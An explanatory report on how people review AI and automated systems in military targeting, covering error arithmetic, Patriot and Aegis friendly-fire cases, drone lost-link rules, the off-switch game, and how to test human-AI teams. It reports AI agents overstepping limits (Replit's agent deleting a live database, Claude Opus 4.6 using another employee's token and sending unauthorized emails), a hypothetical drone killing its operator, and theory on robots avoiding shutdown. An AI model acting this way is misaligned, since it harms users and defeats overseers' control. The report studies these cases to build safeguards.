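
The number of errors that survive a review is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of items, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of those wrong items that the reviewers catch. With 1,000 items, an error rate of 5% and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, 50 items are wrong, the reviewers catch 30 and 20 get through. (The figures here and in the rest of this calculation are invented.)

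| Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 98% | 1 |

In the formula, *c* falls as *N* rises, because reviewers have less time for each item. If the twenty reviewers get 300 items a day, they can give each one more than three times as much attention, and they might catch 80% of the errors. Three errors then get through, compared with 20 before. Most of that improvement comes from the shorter list, but the rate of missed errors per item has also halved, from 2% to 1%.

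How well reviewers catch errors also depends on how often errors occur. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them. Suppose a software update cuts the error rate from 5% of plans to 1%, and the reviewers grow bored and catch 30% of errors instead of 60%. In every 1,000 plans, they would miss seven errors. That is fewer than the 20 they missed before the update, but more than the four they would miss if they still caught 60%.

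Reviewers who catch many errors may also reject many correct items. A reviewer could catch all 50 errors by rejecting everything, so any report of *c* needs to include the share of correct items that the same reviewers rejected.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A staff can ask reviewers to reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier versions of meals with advice from an AI system. Some had to commit to an answer first, and others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the arrangement less. Answering first does not fully prevent automation bias, which still appeared among Horowitz and Kahn's respondents, who also gave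 their own answers first. The method suits single important questions, such as the ship's cargo, but is not feasible for 1,000 targets.

Tracing each claim to its source would probably have helped most in the ship case. The reviewer has to open the source, because a model's citation may not support the sentence beside it. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences. Current models are likely to do better, but reviewers should still check their citations the same way. If secrecy rules keep the reviewer from opening the intercept, the report should at least state which claims rest on material the reviewer has not seen.

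The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on giving them different information, such as fresh imagery or a local telephone directory, and preferably not showing them the first reviewer's answer. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, and 8 of the 50 errors get through instead of 20. But in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews watching the same machine in a flight simulation missed problems it hadn't flagged and followed its wrong instructions as often as people working alone. If two officers read the same old database entry for the warehouse, the second adds very little to the check.

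The same study found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the machine but no better at noticing what it had left out. Such training is therefore worth giving, but it won't help much when a plan omits something.

With a label on AI-written text, the commanders would have known that a chatbot was involved. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 Americans and Britons. People rated the labeled headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. So a label lowers trust in everything that carries it, without helping the reader find the false part. Labels will also soon be everywhere, since TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's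 chatbot service, within five months. To be useful, a label has to be specific. "AI assisted with this report" could mean that software corrected the spelling. "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has checked the manifest" would have stopped the operation before any aircraft took off.

The case for a cap on volume rests on the arithmetic above, and no experiment seems to have tested a cap on a military staff. A cap also delays some strikes, so a launcher that nobody strikes on the first day can fire on the second. A commander could reduce that risk by exempting targets that immediately threaten the force.

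| Safeguard | What it might have done about the ship | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The analyst would have had a reading of the manifest to set against the chatbot's | A few minutes for each question |
| Tracing claims | Somebody would have opened the manifest before the report went out | Access to secret sources |
| A second reviewer with other data | Shipping records might have contradicted the finding | Another trained person |
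| A specific label | Commanders would have known who, or what, named the cargo | Honest labeling by people in a hurry |
| A cap on volume | Probably nothing, as it was a single report | Targets left for later |

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose more demanding habits. Commanders would write an account of their reasoning that others can audit, designated staff would argue against the machine's recommendation, and the headquarters would record signs of bias and keep a way of working without the software. They want military academies to teach these habits because they fear that officers who always defer to a machine never develop the judgment to overrule it. The worry is plausible and the proposals are sensible, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite no trial of them. The written account is the habit most likely to become a formality, because a staff that already uses a language model for reports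 will be tempted to have it write the commander's reasons too.

Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the U.S. government use different AI tools under different rules, and that there is no single set of standards for verifying what the tools produce. A source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

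### What an approval is worth

On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed this problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but doesn't write laws. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the argument that human approval may not ensure control. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that having an approval button doesn't show that a person is in control.

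A record that an officer clicked the approval button doesn't show whether the officer examined anything, or whether anyone in that job had ever refused approval.

Approval still has value. Even the imperfect reviewers in the calculation stopped 30 of the 50 wrong strikes, and people did stop the boarding of the ship, though late. Requiring approval also gives another person a chance to object, which a fully automatic process may not. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Petrov had reasons that the computer lacked. He thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

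His case agrees with the best summary of the experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of the experiments resemble war, but the pattern suggests that an approving officer adds much more by supplying facts the machine lacks, such as that a warehouse is now a clinic, than by re-measuring the distance to a target.

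An approval step can do harm if people earlier in the process take less care because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes. If this raised the error rate on the list of 1,000 from 5% to 12%, reviewers who caught 60% of the errors would let 48 through, almost as many as the 50 that would have passed with careful analysts and no review.

A headquarters can use its log to get some evidence of whether officers are checking the items they approve. If 5% of the items are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, an officer should refuse about three items in 100. Assuming the errors are spread evenly, the chance that such an officer would approve 100 items in a row is about 5%. So hundreds of approvals with no refusals mean either that the items are much more accurate than anyone has claimed or that nobody is checking them. The commander could find out by giving twenty approved items to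 somebody with time and other sources, and counting the mistakes. This would be better than setting a quota for refusals, which officers would meet by rejecting whatever was easiest to reject.

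## Letting the machine act, and what it does when its instructions run out

Even a careful officer can stop an attack only if the machine can contact headquarters and there is time to reply. Armed forces have long built weapons for situations where contact or time is lacking. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, names four that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions: the Phalanx gun on warships, the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missile battery, and Harpy-type munitions, which circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive on it. Some have been in service for decades, so there is a longer record of their mistakes than of anything language models have done.

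### Why commanders delegate an attack

Jamming is the reason people give most often for letting a machine act on its own. A pilot steers a small drone by radio, and an enemy can make it crash by drowning out the signal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

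Speed is the older reason for letting the machine act. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part directly.

Supervising a large force of drones also takes many people. If one operator can properly watch five drones (an invented figure), a force of 200 drones needs 40 operators on duty at once, and more to relieve them.

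These reasons support different conclusions. A crew facing a ballistic missile has no time to ask anyone. A drone whose link has been jammed may have an hour of battery left and could fly home. It needs instructions for when it loses contact, but these need not include attacking. The shortage of operators is a matter of cost, and a commander can also deal with it by sending fewer drones.

### Bounds, and the instruction for a lost link

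A commander who delegates an attack exercises judgment beforehand by setting bounds. Suppose the battalion sends four armed drones to watch the road east of the bridge before dawn. The order might contain the following.

| Bound | Invented instruction |
|---|---|
| Area | The road from the crossroads to the east bank; nothing within 200 meters of the clinic |
| Time | 0400 to 0600 |
| Target | Tanks and other tracked vehicles |
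| Number | Four attacks in total, then report |
| Abort | A person on foot within 100 meters of the target; a position error above 20 meters; an order to stop |
| Lost link | Start no attack; climb and circle west of the river for ten minutes; then land at the battalion's field |

The target type is the weakest limit, though it looks like the most important, because it depends on recognition software that may be wrong. A drone can track the time, and usually its position, much more reliably than it can distinguish a tank from a bus. If it mistakes buses for tanks, the area and time limits restrict the harm to one stretch of road for two hours.

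Larger uncrewed aircraft carry a similar lost-link routine. Typically the aircraft climbs to regain the signal, circles at a set point, and flies home if the link does not return. The routine failed in August 2010, when a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland and a software fault kept it from following its instructions. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required, at a minimum, that a weapon whose operators choose its targets not pick new ones itself after losing contact.

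One military argument against making every drone return home when jammed is that an enemy who learns this can drive them all away with a jammer. Under mission command, a captain without a radio would keep going, using what doctrine calls disciplined initiative. But Hepworth and colleagues describe shared understanding of the problem as a core requirement for that initiative, and a drone has only what someone loaded before takeoff. It also can't distinguish enemy jamming from a broken antenna or a headquarters that has stopped transmitting because the war has ended.

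### The Tornado

The best-documented case of a weapon crew cut off from information about the wider situation comes from the invasion of Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry, which found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it with the identification friend or foe system (IFF), which sends a radio signal and waits for a coded reply, but received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense.

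| Question | What the battery had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | A match with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Criteria limited to the threat known from Iraq |
| Is it friendly? | No reply to the encrypted signal | A reply from the Tornado, whose IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew; the unencrypted codes that coalition aircraft also used, which were not loaded |
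| What else is flying? | A radio relay through a neighboring battery | Its own voice and data links to battalion headquarters, still in transit from the United States |

The Tornado had followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. The inquiry also found that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

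The software counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A reply can also be missing because a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed or because the air-defense battery lacks the right codes, and the crew had no quick way to tell which explanation was right. Drone designers must similarly decide how a drone should interpret a lost link.

People launched the missile that hit the Tornado, though the case is sometimes cited as one of a weapon firing on its own. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was working without direct links to its battalion. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The computer also applied its criteria. Two airmen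 died because neither the crew nor the computer had the facts that other people had.

### The second look that failed

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired a missile at it, causing no casualties.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired, but the engagement computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile that was really a Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. A second battery and the command center above them reported the same missile. Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), says these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". But the three reports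 were not independent. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track.

Accounts differ on the last order before the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. With the computers in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire without another order, and one did. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it. The two accounts are compatible, because the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley's is more useful because it shows the weakness of relying on launchers not being ready to prevent automatic fire, since officers would ready them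 when they saw a threat.

### What the investigations found

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defense systems didn't share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the crews running it had learned to trust the software. That procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war.

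Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would give about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The error rate is hypothetical, but the other figures are the board's. In fact, two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three in 12 by including the F-16 incident, but no Patriot fired in that one.

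Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic to hit. The Army advised the first Patriot crews not to use the mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army considered the results a success, and it became normal practice after the war. Hawley says he warned against this in 1992, without effect. He has an interest in having been right, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the automatic procedures.

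Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), criticizes the institution more than the crews. Hawley writes that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and units tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' grasp of other air traffic.

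Ding puts more weight on procurement. The manufacturer, Raytheon, did not test whether operators could cope until near the end of development, when it was too late to change the design. Late testing helps explain why the IFF and classification problems survived so long. It explains the false track less well, because even earlier tests might easily have missed a fault that appears only when several radars follow one aircraft.

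### The same machine on a ship

The Navy's Aegis system can do nearly everything Patriot can, including firing by itself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two mode by mode in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study. In both systems, people can identify every radar contact themselves, let the computer identify them, let it recommend targets, or let it fire unless someone stops it.

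The Army and Navy use these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy can also switch on separate rules, such as one that sends IFF queries only within a certain area. Hawley mainly complained that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence it.

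A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system may be faulty, and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. But if time is short, it says they must assume the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew in Kuwait made the same assumption.

The Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship, so the Navy's way is not clearly safer. Kahn and colleagues give the usual account, in which the crew misread correct information from the computer, but Ding describes evidence that the computer may have misled them. It may have merged the airliner's track with one from another ship and given it a new number. By the time the crew asked about the old number, the computer had reassigned it to a Navy aircraft that was landing. If so, the system had the right data about the airliner but gave the crew data about a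 different plane, without alerting them that the number had changed.

In a third, more recent case, on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody was seriously injured. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data network linking ships and jets had been degrading and the IFF had been failing for weeks, and that the strike group had done almost nothing about the IFF faults. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy then spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy's own summary, carried by SeaWaves, emphasizes human factors, citing too little joint training and too little willingness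 on the ship to challenge a mistake.

The battery in Kuwait and the Gettysburg belonged to services with opposite habits, yet in both cases the IFF and the data links were in poor condition. With so few accidents, nobody can separate the effect of habits from that of equipment. Experiments might do so, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of West Point cadets, that behavioral research on automation bias in military settings is limited. Meanwhile, a commander could treat a broken IFF or data link as a reason to withdraw some of a weapon's authority to fire. The risk is that a ship that holds fire at every unknown contact will sooner or later be hit, and Houthi forces had tried to hit Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in the preceding months.

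### Act, ask or wait

A small calculation with invented values helps show when a machine should act on its own. Suppose one of the drones by the bridge has found what seems to be a tank. If it is an enemy tank, attacking gains 10. If it is a bus or a friendly tank, attacking loses 100. Asking an officer loses 3, because of the delay and the risk that the enemy detects the transmission, but the answer establishes whether the target is an enemy tank. Waiting is worth 0.

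Let *p* be the probability that the picture is right. The expected values are:

- act: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*)
- ask: 10*p* − 3, because the officer allows the attack if the picture is right and stops it if not
- wait: 0

| *p* | Act | Ask | Wait | Best with a link | Best without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −78 | −1 | 0 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.50 | −45 | 2 | 0 | Ask | Wait |
| 0.90 | −1 | 6 | 0 | Ask | Wait |
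| 0.95 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 0 | Ask | Act |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 0 | Act | Act |

Acting is better than asking only when the expected loss from a mistake, 100(1 − *p*), is less than the loss of 3 from asking, which requires *p* above 0.97. If someone cuts the link, the drone can no longer ask, and acting is better than waiting when 110*p* is more than 100, which requires *p* above about 0.91.

Between those two values, for example at 0.95, a drone that follows the calculation will ask while it has a link and attack once it has none. An enemy that jams the drone might therefore make it more dangerous to the buses on the road, and a commander should know this before approving such a rule.

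The thresholds also depend on how much harm waiting does. Waiting does no harm in the drone's case, because the tank will probably still be there in ten minutes, but holding fire can be fatal for a battery under missile attack. If waiting loses 50 whenever the threat is real, acting beats waiting at any *p* above 0.625. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (82%) were correct. That record is much too poor to justify firing without asking on the drone's numbers, but it is good enough on the battery's if there is really no time to ask. The argument about Patriot is therefore largely about whether the crew could have waited a few more seconds.

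### The estimate the machine makes of itself

The weak point is *p*, the probability that the drone's picture is right. The drone's software can only estimate *p* from the same data as the picture.

Suppose the drone attacks in 100 cases where it puts *p* at 0.98, but its picture is right in only 85 of them. It estimates that attacking gains 7.8 per case, but attacking actually loses an average of 6.5, while asking would have gained 5.5. The drone didn't ask because its estimate of *p* was above 0.97, and the estimate was that high because the software lacked facts that would have lowered it. If nobody has recorded that the building beside the bridge is a clinic, the software treats it as a warehouse, and the consistency of the building's record raises *p*.

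The rule therefore produces the fewest questions where they would do the most good.

A staff can compensate in several ways. It can use the machine's measured record instead of the machine's own estimate, so that a drone whose targets proved right 85% of the time in tests may never act as if the figure were 98%. It can require the machine to ask in certain cases whatever its estimate, such as when the building record is more than a year old or the target is near housing. Or it can raise the threshold for a lost link from 0.91 to 0.97, so that losing the link never permits an attack the drone would otherwise have asked about. When the estimate is 0.94, the higher threshold gives up an expected gain of 3.4, which is a small loss if the estimate may be a few points too high.

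Authority can also expire. Suppose the true *p* is 0.98 when the link fails, and each hour there is a 2% chance that something relevant changes, such as the brigade's own tanks starting to use the road. After three hours *p* falls to 0.92, and after four to 0.90, which is below the threshold for acting without a link. An onboard clock can enforce a three-hour limit even though no onboard sensor can detect the change.

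### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice in theory. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a robot working for a person. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The action's value to the person, *U*, may be negative. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

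If the robot acts, its expected payoff is the average of *U*. If it switches itself off, its payoff is 0. If it defers, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the robot's expected payoff is the average of max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, deferring is always at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

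With the drone's numbers and no penalty for asking, deferring at *p* = 0.99 is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 8.9. The difference of 1 comes from the 1% chance of avoiding a loss of 100. At *p* = 1 the difference disappears, so the robot no longer has an incentive to leave the switch alone. The result supports designing machines that remain uncertain about what people want, instead of giving them a fixed score to maximize.

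The conditions are strict, and a battlefield breaks most of them.

The drone must be able to ask without penalty. With a penalty of 3, it stops deferring at 0.97. If the link is down, it can't defer at all.

*The person must decide well.* Suppose the officer approves 10% of bad actions and rejects 10% of good ones. Even if asking has no drawback of its own, acting is better than deferring for any *p* above about 0.99. If the officer is wrong 40% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.94. A machine built on this principle would defer less to a tired or hurried officer, and most armed forces would find that unacceptable.

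*The person must know the relevant facts.* In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues showed that when a person and a robot each see only part of the situation, the robot will sometimes do best by avoiding being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot shares their aims.

*The robot's beliefs must allow for the truth.* Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error can give the robot beliefs that leave out what the person really wants. The robot may then be confidently wrong and ignore the order to stop. The drone with no information about the clinic has the same kind of problem.

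The theorem gives a reason to build doubt into a machine, but it can't guarantee that the machine will stop when ordered. No fielded weapon is publicly known to have such doubt built in. A separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon enforces an order to stop better than any calculation, because it works whatever the value of *p*.

### The drone that killed its operator

Many people know this problem from an account of a drone simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's write-up, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers took points away for the killing, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's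 orders.

News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the outcome was plausible.

The story isn't evidence about any drone. As a thought experiment, it describes a machine for which *p* is always 1, because its score can't be wrong about what the commander wants. Taking points away for killing the operator, like the penalty the staff added to the bridge formula, blocks one bad plan but leaves the next one available.

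### Whether language models notice what is missing

Language models can put a question in plain words, which a Patriot computer can't. Researchers have tested how well the models judge when to do so.

*QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but picked the right question only 40 to 50% of the time in logic and planning problems. These models could often solve the complete version of a problem, so identifying the missing fact is a separate skill. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on questions that had no answer or lacked context. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves results on mathematics and code, made models 24% worse on average at declining to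 answer.

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from programming tasks. The AI models they tested had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones and usually went ahead without asking. When the models asked, their results improved by up to 74%.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the MA-Bench planning exercises, models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that on the most complex tasks, the company's programming tool Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The study doesn't show whether those were the right questions, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

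An agent can also exceed its authority even when its instructions are complete. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the model sometimes acted without permission when working as an agent. During internal use, it found another employee's access token and used it to finish a task instead of asking the user to log in. In some tests, it sent emails that nobody had authorized.

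These results apply most directly to language models in a headquarters, such as a planning assistant with permission to send messages. They are much less informative about Patriot, or about a drone's image tracker, which follows fixed rules and contains no language model. They also don't provide a rate for military use, because the tasks were programming and puzzles, the users were nearly always available to answer, and most mistakes could be undone. The military setting is harder in each of those respects, though a weapon's task is often narrower, which should help.

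After the database was lost, Replit separated its customers' test data from their live data so that an agent's mistake during development couldn't affect the live data. The same remedy suits military systems very well. A battalion can give a planning assistant no account that can issue orders, and it can use a separate device to keep a drone's warhead disarmed outside the permitted area. Both safeguards work even if the model doesn't detect a problem.

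### Finishing an attack without a link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a person usually chooses the target for drones that finish an attack on their own. A pilot flies toward the target by video and marks it, and a small onboard computer tracks its image for the last few hundred meters or more. Jamming is often strongest over this final stretch, and even without jamming, a low-flying drone may lose its signal behind a hill.

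Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. These figures are wartime estimates rather than results from controlled trials, and they count any hit on the marked object, whether or not it was the right target.

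Such a drone doesn't need an estimate of *p* to choose a target, because the pilot has already chosen one. But the tracker can slip from a truck to the car beside it, and nobody can call the drone off if a family walks out of a house after the link is lost. The distance the drone flies alone is therefore one of the bounds, and a commander who accepts 300 meters may reasonably refuse three kilometers.

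Claims of greater independence are harder to check. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had, on a small scale, found and attacked targets without a human operator. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had automated some functions, such as navigation and target recognition, but had no fully autonomous weapons in regular use.

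Both sides also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable, often 10 to 20 kilometers long, so that the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The cable is heavy and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs its own pilot, so the method doesn't ease the shortage of operators.

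## Testing the team and learning from its failures

The hit rates from Ukraine measure how often a drone reaches the object its pilot marked. They don't show how often pilots marked the wrong object, or whether pilots choose less carefully when they know the drone will finish the attack by itself. Answering those questions requires testing the pilot and the drone separately, and then together.

### Three scores

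Suppose a staff plants false facts in practice briefings, for example by labeling a clinic as a warehouse. The figures below are invented.

| Who checks the briefings | False facts caught |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 70% |
| Officers alone | 60% |
| Both, each searching independently | 88% |
| Both, but officers notice only 10% of what the software misses | 73% |
| The same, and officers also dismiss one correct warning in five | 59% |

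In the last row, officers with good software do slightly worse than officers without it. Testing the software and the officers separately would not have revealed this. A test of the team alone would have produced the 59% but not shown whether the software had helped or hurt.

The 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 suggest that such losses are common. They compared groups using Hedges' *g*, which gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and teams did better when creating content. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, so the losses might be limited to older systems.

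They seem to have persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of those without it. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments.

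Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. In the other 397, a reader can see that the software helped people, but not whether people and software together did better than the software would have done alone.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports giving the officer the questions that need outside knowledge. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the study, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average doesn't show how any one headquarters would do.

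A better AI can make the team using it perform worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A staff should therefore test its people and software together again after a software upgrade, even if the software alone scores higher.

### A briefing with one fact changed

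A test for a headquarters could start with a realistic briefing and a response that experienced planners have agreed on beforehand. The testers then change one fact. In the bridge example, they might prepare three versions:

- a complete briefing, which mentions the clinic and the brigade's crossing in two days;
- a briefing with the sentence about the crossing removed;
- a briefing that calls the clinic a warehouse, although a medical report in the same file mentions patients there.

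The fact that testers change or remove has to affect which plan is right, because otherwise nobody has much reason to notice the change. A false fact also has to contradict something that somebody could find in the file or by telephone, or only a lucky guess would expose it. Testers should also vary the kind of fact, since a staff that reliably spots an old building label may still miss a blank where the purpose should be.

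Each version goes to the software alone, to officers alone and to officers using the software. Different officers take each version, because anyone who had read about the clinic in one version would remember it in the next. Observers record whether the software flagged the problem, whether the officer noticed it, and whether the officer acted on it before approving the plan. They also count warnings on the complete briefing, because software that flagged every sentence would otherwise get a perfect score.

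Suppose ten officers have ten minutes each, and six of them notice the false label after 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 minutes. It is more useful to report that 30% had noticed after five minutes and 60% by the deadline than to report the average of 5.3 minutes, which leaves out the four who never noticed. A commander can use the two percentages to set the time for review.

Planted errors should also be rare. People searching pictures for tools missed a far larger share of them when few pictures contained one, so officers who expect an error in every second briefing will do better in the test than at work. The testers must keep the false warehouse out of the live database, where a real staff might find it.

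### Trials that come close

No published military trial appears to measure all of this. Several of the experiments described earlier cover part of it.

| Trial | What was missing or wrong | Software's response | People's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestBench | One necessary fact | Measured | No people took part |
| Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation | An event the aid did not report | Scripted by the researchers | Measured |
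| Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study | The suggested assessment | Scripted by the researchers | Measured |
| MA-Bench | Nothing on purpose, but models overlooked facts in the documents | Measured | No people wrote briefs |
| DASH | No planted errors in the public accounts | Valid plans counted | Valid plans counted and timed |

QuestBench is the closest match for testing the software, and the flight simulation is the closest for testing the people. The Army strategists' exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan was accidentally a withheld-fact test, but it had no version with all the facts for comparison. DASH already times crews with and without software, so adapting it would be fairly easy. The Air Force would have to remove a fact from some of the scenarios and publish how many crews noticed it was missing.

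### How many trials are enough

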